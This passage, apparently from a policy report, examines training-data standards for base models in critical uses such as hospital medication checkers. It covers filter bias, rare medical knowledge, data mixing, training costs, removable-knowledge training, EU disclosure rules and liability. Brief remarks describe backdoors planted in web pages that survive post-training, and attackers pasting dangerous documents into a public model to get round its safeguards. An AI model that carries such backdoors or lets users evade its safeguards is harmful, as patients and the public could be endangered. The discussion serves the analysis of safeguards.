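The model had learned by comparing recordings from the same patient with recordings from other patients. When a batch of training examples mixed several hospitals, it could tell patients apart partly by quirks in each hospital's recordings instead of by their hearts. When the researchers limited each batch to ECGs from one collection, the errors in Brazil and Shanghai fell to 8.0 and 7.4 years. Language models learn differently and may not fail this way. But both versions of the model would have met a standard that only required data from several hospitals.

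*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports a better outcome. Its model, trained on 650,000 patient stays in the United States, Europe and China, also worked in hospitals outside its training data.

### Dialects and subjects that filters remove

Filters can narrow a corpus in ways developers did not intend. Longpre and colleagues review several studies of this. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that C4, after filtering, had little English text from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria, and they recommended against filtering. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3 tended to give higher scores to text from wealthier areas, and that its scores were unrelated to factual accuracy. Other researchers found that attempts to make models less toxic, including data filters, can make them worse at predicting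 text from underrepresented groups.

Filtering can also weaken a model on whole subjects. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered scores on biomedical questions by 3.3%, although the smaller corpus may explain some of that. Filters for sexual language presumably also remove some advice on sexual health. Quality filters have a similar weakness. The classifier in this study gave PubMed papers low scores because they didn't resemble the books and encyclopedia articles that served as its standard for good writing.

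This matters for a public service, such as a benefits office or an emergency line, because it cannot choose its users. Suppose that 5% of callers speak a dialect that a filter has mostly removed from the training data, and the model's error rate for them rises from 4% to 12%. The overall error rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%, so the service could easily miss the problem unless it measures each group's errors separately.

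Filtering less is risky, because the service also must not insult its callers. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) still found much hate speech and sexual content in the filtered C4 and recommended better filters. These studies are all several years old, and newer filters may be fairer to dialects. However, the English filter that Mohri and colleagues tested drops any page with a low enough English score. Pages that mix English with another language are likely candidates for removal, though the team did not measure this.

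### A rare drug reaction in two corpora

The most important cases for a medication checker may be ones that few people have written about. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many pretraining documents mention the subject and the answer together. Retrieval reduced this dependence. More recent work suggests the problem persists in medicine. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), errors were concentrated on rare terms, including uncommon drug compounds. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's signs and symptoms.

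Training on medical text does not remove the problem, because most medical facts are rare even there. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, counted how often related medical terms, such as a disease and its treatment, appeared in the same PubMed paper. About 81% of the pairs in their test set appeared together in fewer than ten papers. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate on these pairs than on pairs that appeared in at least 1,000.

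To see what a developer can do about a rare fact, suppose, with invented numbers, that a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 300 documents about a rare drug reaction. The developer also has a curated medical corpus of 25 billion tokens, roughly the size of MIMIC-III and PubMed combined, which contains 60 of those documents.

| Training text | Tokens read | Original documents on the reaction | Times the model reads about it | Readings per billion tokens |
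|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad corpus, once | 15 trillion | 300 | 300 | 0.02 |
| Curated corpus, once | 25 billion | 60 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Curated corpus, five times | 125 billion | 60 | 300 | 2.4 |
| Broad corpus, with the curated part five times | 15.1 trillion | 300 | 540 | 0.036 |
| The same, plus ten rewritten versions of each document | 15.1 trillion | 300 | 3,540 | 0.23 |

The broad corpus has five times as many documents about the reaction, but they are 120 times less concentrated. Training on the curated part five times reduces that gap to a factor of 67. Adding the rewritten versions reduces it to a factor of 10. If each version has 1,000 tokens, they add only 3 million tokens, compared with 100 billion for the extra passes.

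A small model can fail to learn facts that make up too little of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Once the share passed 30%, it began to learn them. The researchers explain that a model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces its overall error most, so the model doesn't store facts that come up too rarely. Larger models can learn from a smaller share. The models also learned more when the team used fewer biographies or added short rewordings, since each remaining fact then came up more often.

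A small model that runs on a hospital's own server might therefore learn more about the reaction from the curated corpus. A large model would probably do better with 300 different documents, because the checker will meet the reaction in many forms, from a formal diagnosis to a nurse's hurried note. *Facts in Stats* (2025) offers some support for this. Small models trained on artificial data handled facts in unfamiliar settings better when their training text was more varied, but only if they trained for long enough. With less training, a moderate amount of variety worked best.

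### Mixing broad and curated text

Developers can often have both breadth and curation, because good text takes up little of a large corpus and a model can read it more than once. The number of passes is

$$r = \frac{hD}{U}$$

where $D$ is the total number of training tokens, $h$ is the share of them that comes from the curated text, and $U$ is the size of that text. In the example, giving 2.5% of the training to the curated corpus would mean reading it 15 times.

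It is not clear how many passes are too many. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models and found that scarce text could be useful for up to 15 to 20 passes when the rest of the mixture was fresh. The usual rule of thumb for repeating an entire corpus is about four passes. But in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) got the best results with about five passes for mathematics and fewer for medical text, so the five passes in the example may already be too many. They suggest finding the number on a small model first. If the amount of training grows in proportion to the model's size, a number that is safe for the small model should also be safe for a larger one.

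Setting too strict a threshold for the curated part can also make the model worse. Sedova and colleagues compared training repeatedly on the top 1% of web pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, with training on a broader selection from about the top 10%. The narrow selection led to a higher final loss (2.80 versus 2.33) because the model had read the same pages too many times.

Breadth and curation conflict when model capacity or compute is limited. Learning from general web pages then leaves a small model less capacity for pages about drugs, and filtering or a high share of medical text worked better in the experiments with small models. Breadth and curation also conflict when the broad corpus contains convincing falsehoods about what the model needs to know.

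In the second case, adding text may work better than removing it. Suppose 30 more documents in the broad corpus wrongly say the drug is safe for the patients it harms. About 91% of the documents on the subject are then right. Adding the 3,000 rewritten versions raises that to 99%, without anyone having to find the false ones. This would do nothing about a backdoor. The developer would also have to be sure that the 300 originals are correct, because rewriting them would multiply any mistakes. They are 750 words each, so a pharmacist could read all 300 in about 15 hours.

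## Setting standards when one base model serves many uses

Extra documents about a rare drug reaction help only if the developer knows, before training, that someone will use the model to check prescriptions. Premise 5, that whoever chooses the corpus can know the use, is false in this strict form for most base models. The developer chooses the corpus before most customers have thought of a use for the model. A hospital that later classes its medication checker as high-risk cannot change the text the base model was trained on.

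The developer of a base model can safely assume that some hospitals will use it, but cannot know that one of them will let a tool built on it approve drug orders without a pharmacist. Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem*, a post on legal liability, argues that anyone who trained a base model on Common Crawl, the public web archive, in 2024 would have known that people would use the model for medical, legal and financial work. That is enough warning to keep records of sources and check that medicine is well covered, but not enough to define the conditions in which the model must work, a step that aviation rules require before anyone collects data.

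### Two products from one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they have the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

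A team defending a power company's network needs a model that understands attacks, but a content standard written for the general public might exclude that knowledge. Anthropic gives both groups the same model and varies the safeguards and access rules. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports separate scores for the two products on only one benchmark, a test of scientific research, where Fable got 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The company attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. By default, Mythos customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

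This arrangement costs far less than training two models, and the developer can change it after release. But it could cause trouble for a hospital using the public version. When Anthropic introduced the pairing in June, Fable's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that this would sometimes happen to harmless requests, though the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and a hospital pharmacy that regularly asks about poisonous doses could have a higher rate. Some of its answers might then come from a model the hospital had never tested.

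### What a separate model would cost

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a model as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

For their filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which gives about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The real figure was $3.1 \times 10^{22}$, mainly because the team recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. Each run took 15,632 processor-hours, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and would cost about $47,000 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues report that a computing contract worth $476,000 covered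 all the project's pretraining runs.

Frontier models take far more computation to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, pointed out that because it says "most", Fable and Mythos could have used more. If a frontier model takes roughly $10^{26}$ operations, that is about 4,400 times the computation in one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs.

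The table applies the same hardware, efficiency and price to four models. The Lang1 row assumes one pass through its corpus, and the Qwen row uses Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Lang1 hospital model | 1 billion | 707 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $9,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | $47,000 |
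| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 36 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $6 million |
| Frontier model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $10^{26}$ | $200 million |

These prices cover one successful run and exclude staff, data and failed attempts. Even so, a hospital group could afford to train a small model of its own. Such a model might predict readmissions well, but it would not necessarily be good at checking medications. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models were good enough for the experiment, and acknowledge that other open models of similar size are more capable. Recreating Qwen3-14B, which a Chinese hospital used to review prescriptions, would cost about $6 million. A national health service could pay that, but few individual hospitals would, because they can download the original for free.

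### What filtering would cost

Filtering is cheap by comparison, and for large models it is almost free. Suppose that a classifier with $P_f$ parameters reads a share $s$ of the corpus. It makes predictions without learning from them, so it needs about $2sP_fD$ operations. This grows with the number of tokens and does not depend on the size of the model that the developer will train. As a share of the training computation, it is

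$$\frac{2sP_fD}{6PD} = \frac{sP_f}{3P}$$

The final classifier that Rathi and Radford built to find medical tokens has 224 million parameters. Running it over every token adds about 4% to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only 0.07% for a model with 100 billion.

About two-thirds of the computation O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering went to work that a developer does only once, such as having a large model label example documents. If the rest grew in proportion to the corpus, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.002% of the computation in a frontier training run.

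A mistake in the filter could cost much more. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and then have to start again. Retraining a frontier model could cost another $200 million. Testing the filter on small models first would reduce the risk, but those tests may not show what a large model can learn from pages the filter missed.

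### Four designs

Developers and regulators could plan for critical uses in at least four ways.

| Design | Who pays | What is lost | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict standard for every base model | Developers, and through them all customers | Any subject the standard excludes, for everyone | One corpus per model, if inspectors get access |
| A separate corpus for critical uses | The hospitals or agencies that need it | Breadth, and probably much general ability | The source of everything in the corpus |
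| One training run with removable knowledge | The developer | Some training efficiency | By testing, whether the removed knowledge is gone |
| A filtered model plus retrieval for trusted users | The developer for the filter, users for retrieval | Background knowledge of the filtered subject | What is in the database and who has used it |

A single strict *content* standard could not suit both the pharmacy, which needs toxicology, and the public chatbot, which might be safer without it.

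A single *evidence* standard avoids this conflict and spreads the cost. Suppose documenting a frontier corpus costs $10 million, 5% of the cost of training, and 500 regulated products use the model. Each product's share is $20,000, far less than its maker would pay to build and document a corpus. Games companies that use the same model could reasonably object that they would probably pay a little towards hospitals' safety too, but this is a minor objection.

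A separate corpus makes most sense for a buyer with a narrow job or a lot of money. A large country's defence ministry could easily find $200 million for the military model that Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to consider, but finding the text would be harder. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the main poisoning experiments, $10^{26}$ operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. No ministry is likely to have anything close to that much fully traceable text. It would have to accept a much smaller model, repeat its records many times or fill the gap with web pages, which would bring back the problem the separate corpus was meant to solve.

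### Training knowledge into removable parts

The third design, one training run with removable knowledge, would let a developer sell a full model and a restricted one without training twice. The original method is gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. A gradient is the list of small changes, one per parameter, that would make the model's next prediction slightly better. Gradient routing controls which parts of the model learn from which text:

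1. The developer labels the text on a dangerous subject, such as virology.
2. It reserves some of the model's parameters for that subject.
3. During training, the model reads all the text. When it reads labelled text, the developer blocks changes to the general parameters, so that mainly the reserved ones learn.
4. When it reads ordinary text, the general parameters learn as usual.
5. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters from the public version and keeps them in the version for trusted users.

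In simplified form, each parameter $\theta_i$ changes according to

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, m_i(x) \, g_i(x)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gradient for the text $x$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the parameter may learn from that text and 0 if it may not.

This could work better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. Once the reserved parameters have learned some virology, they are the part of the model most useful for processing a virology page, so an unlabelled page may still mostly update them. If a filter misses the same page, the whole model trains on it.

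The original version can still let some dangerous knowledge into the general parameters, because it blocks the learning signal only at certain points inside the network and misses some updates to those parameters. It also wastes computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) reports that a model trained with it finished with about the same loss that a model trained with a weak filter had reached 20% of the way through training. If that ratio held for frontier models, matching the filtered model would take five times the computation, and a $200 million training run would become a $1 billion one.

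Shilov and colleagues' own version, selective gradient masking, applies the mask directly to the parameters. They used it to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and the model kept more general knowledge for a given loss of biology than it did with the other variants. Restoring the biology took seven times as many retraining steps as after a conventional unlearning method.

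Later researchers have built the separation into the architecture. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. It proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove, and contrasts this with unlearning methods that change parameters the model also needs for general work. Another 2026 method, GRAM, uses a modular architecture to let developers control who can access capabilities learned in pretraining.

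A hospital could then buy a model with the toxicology part but not the explosives part. But the developer would have more to test, because five removable parts make 32 possible versions, and each could behave differently. The developer would also have to choose the subjects before training, or at least early on, which brings back a milder form of the problem with premise 5. Removable parts also wouldn't help trace the corpus. A backdoor planted in ordinary web pages would probably end up in the general parameters, which every customer gets.

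### Giving trusted users the missing documents

The fourth design keeps the dangerous text in a database instead of the training corpus, a compromise that O'Brien and colleagues suggested for models on a developer's own servers. When a pharmacist logs in, the system checks their credentials, searches the database for passages relevant to the order and adds them to the model's input. An anonymous user gets the same model without access to the database.

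Input to Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens, so adding 5,000 tokens of reference text to an order would cost four cents. A hospital with 10,000 orders a day would pay about $146,000 a year. That is more than it costs to train a small model, but the hospital would be using a much better model.

This design is also the easiest to audit. A pharmacist can read and correct the database, and the logs record who searched for what. If a user proves untrustworthy, the developer can withdraw access immediately, which it could not do if the user had a copy of the model's parameters.

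But an attacker who finds the right documents elsewhere can paste them into the public version. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's use of dangerous text, could prevent this, but it would also stop the hospital's retrieval from working. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking through adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model, so a developer might be able to attach the adapters for the public and detach them for the pharmacy.

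The pharmacy's model would still have too little toxicology knowledge to flag a possible interaction that the search had missed. Removable knowledge would therefore suit the medication checker better, if the technique works at scale.

### What suppliers must disclose

Each of these designs requires the hospital to know something about the supplier's training data. The EU AI Act gives the hospital limited access to this information. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the names of large public data sets and, for most companies, the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. Companies report the quantity of text only in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion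 tokens.

Providers must also give companies that build on their models more technical information, covering the type and origin of the training data, how the provider curated the data, and the model's capabilities and limits. The EU's AI Office can request further details, including how the provider selected the data and looked for unsuitable sources. From the information the provider gives it, a company making a medication checker could learn that the provider had collected pages from a medical site and filtered them for quality, but probably not whether the filter had removed the pages on overdoses.

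The Act also leaves a gap for open models. Providers that release a model and its parameters under a free and open licence do not have to give this technical information to those who build on it, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and Qwen3-14B falls below that line by the estimate above. A hospital that runs such a model on its own server, partly to keep control of its data, could therefore be entitled to less information about the corpus than a customer of a commercial service.

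The Act deals with premise 5 by grading base models on their training computation, which the developer knows, and leaving the use to the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines treat $10^{23}$ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' models, at $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, would fall below even this lower threshold. A hospital that trained a similar model for a critical job would probably escape the duties on general-purpose models, but Article 10 would apply to its training data.

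### What suppliers disclose in practice

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM's models do not compete at the frontier.

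Anthropic discloses little about how it built Mythos, which is typical of frontier developers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary that Anthropic published with the November versions. A hospital moving from one version to the next would have to rely mostly on its own tests to judge the new one.

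### Liability for the base model

*The Foundry Problem* proposes using lawsuits to change this. The base model's provider would be liable for structural defects, which arise in pretraining and include biases, memorised private data and backdoors. The companies that adapt or deploy the model would be liable for instructional defects, which come from fine-tuning, prompts or a poor choice of use.

If a provider followed the AI Data Stewardship Framework, courts would presume that it had not been negligent. The framework's controls include a data inventory, anomaly checks, provenance records and the ability to remove particular examples from a trained model. An injured patient could overturn the presumption by showing that the provider knew of a specific risk and failed to apply or maintain the control meant for it. Before licensing the model, the provider would also have to issue a certificate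 stating which biases it had looked for, how it had tested for memorised personal data and what it had fixed. The post compares the certificate to the safety data sheet that comes with an industrial chemical.

This is an evidence standard that applies whatever the customer does with the model. It deals with premise 5 by requiring the provider to foresee medical use only in general terms. It would also put the duty on the only company that can inspect the corpus.

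The two kinds of defect are harder to separate than the proposal requires. It assumes that companies further down the chain cannot repair structural defects. Some backdoors did survive three stages of clean post-training, but instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference between two companies. It would also be hard to establish which kind of defect had injured a patient. If the checker approved a fatal dose, the cause might be a false web page, a badly worded prompt or faulty reasoning about sound information, and the family's lawyers would need the corpus and considerable expert help to tell them apart. Most of the failures that Normand and colleagues catalogued were not factual errors, so many claims against the base model's provider might fail for lack of proof.

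Casper and colleagues note that several parties in different countries may modify an open model before anyone deploys it, which makes it harder to say who is accountable. The last company in this chain may also be the only one that a court can reach.

### Trade secrets, cost and dependence on a few suppliers

Developers regard the choice and mixture of training data as a trade secret, and the EU Act protects such secrets even in the documents that providers give to their customers. Secrecy also helps security, since attackers could use a list of a model's source domains to decide where to plant text. But a hospital only needs answers to particular questions, such as whether the corpus includes current British prescribing guidance and whether a filter removed toxicology. An independent auditor could examine the corpus in confidence and answer them. Hospitals now rely on the developer alone.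 With an audit, they would rely on the auditor, as airlines rely on the authorities that certify aircraft.

The cost argument is stronger for small developers than for large ones. A $2 million audit would add 1% to the cost of a frontier run, but it would cost more than 40 times as much as training a model like O'Brien and colleagues'. That could stop developers from building the small, purpose-built models that advocates of stricter data standards want. Audit fees that rose with the size of the corpus would help, since a small clinical corpus should take less work to check.

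High fixed costs could also leave critical services with very few suppliers. If only three companies could meet the standard, a third of a country's hospitals might share one base model, and a single backdoor or wrong dose in that model could affect all of them at once. Hospitals could also lose access to the model. Mythos 5 became unavailable to Anthropic's customers for a time in 2026, and the company later restored it to some American organisations with the US government's approval, after export controls were lifted. A hospital that had built its medication checks around such a model would have had to replace it immediately.

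Open models offer some protection, because nobody can recall a copy the hospital has downloaded, and the version it tested will not change. Casper and colleagues consider this permanence a danger when it comes to misuse, but it gives a pharmacy a reason to keep a tested open model in reserve, even if the commercial one is better and has more complete paperwork.
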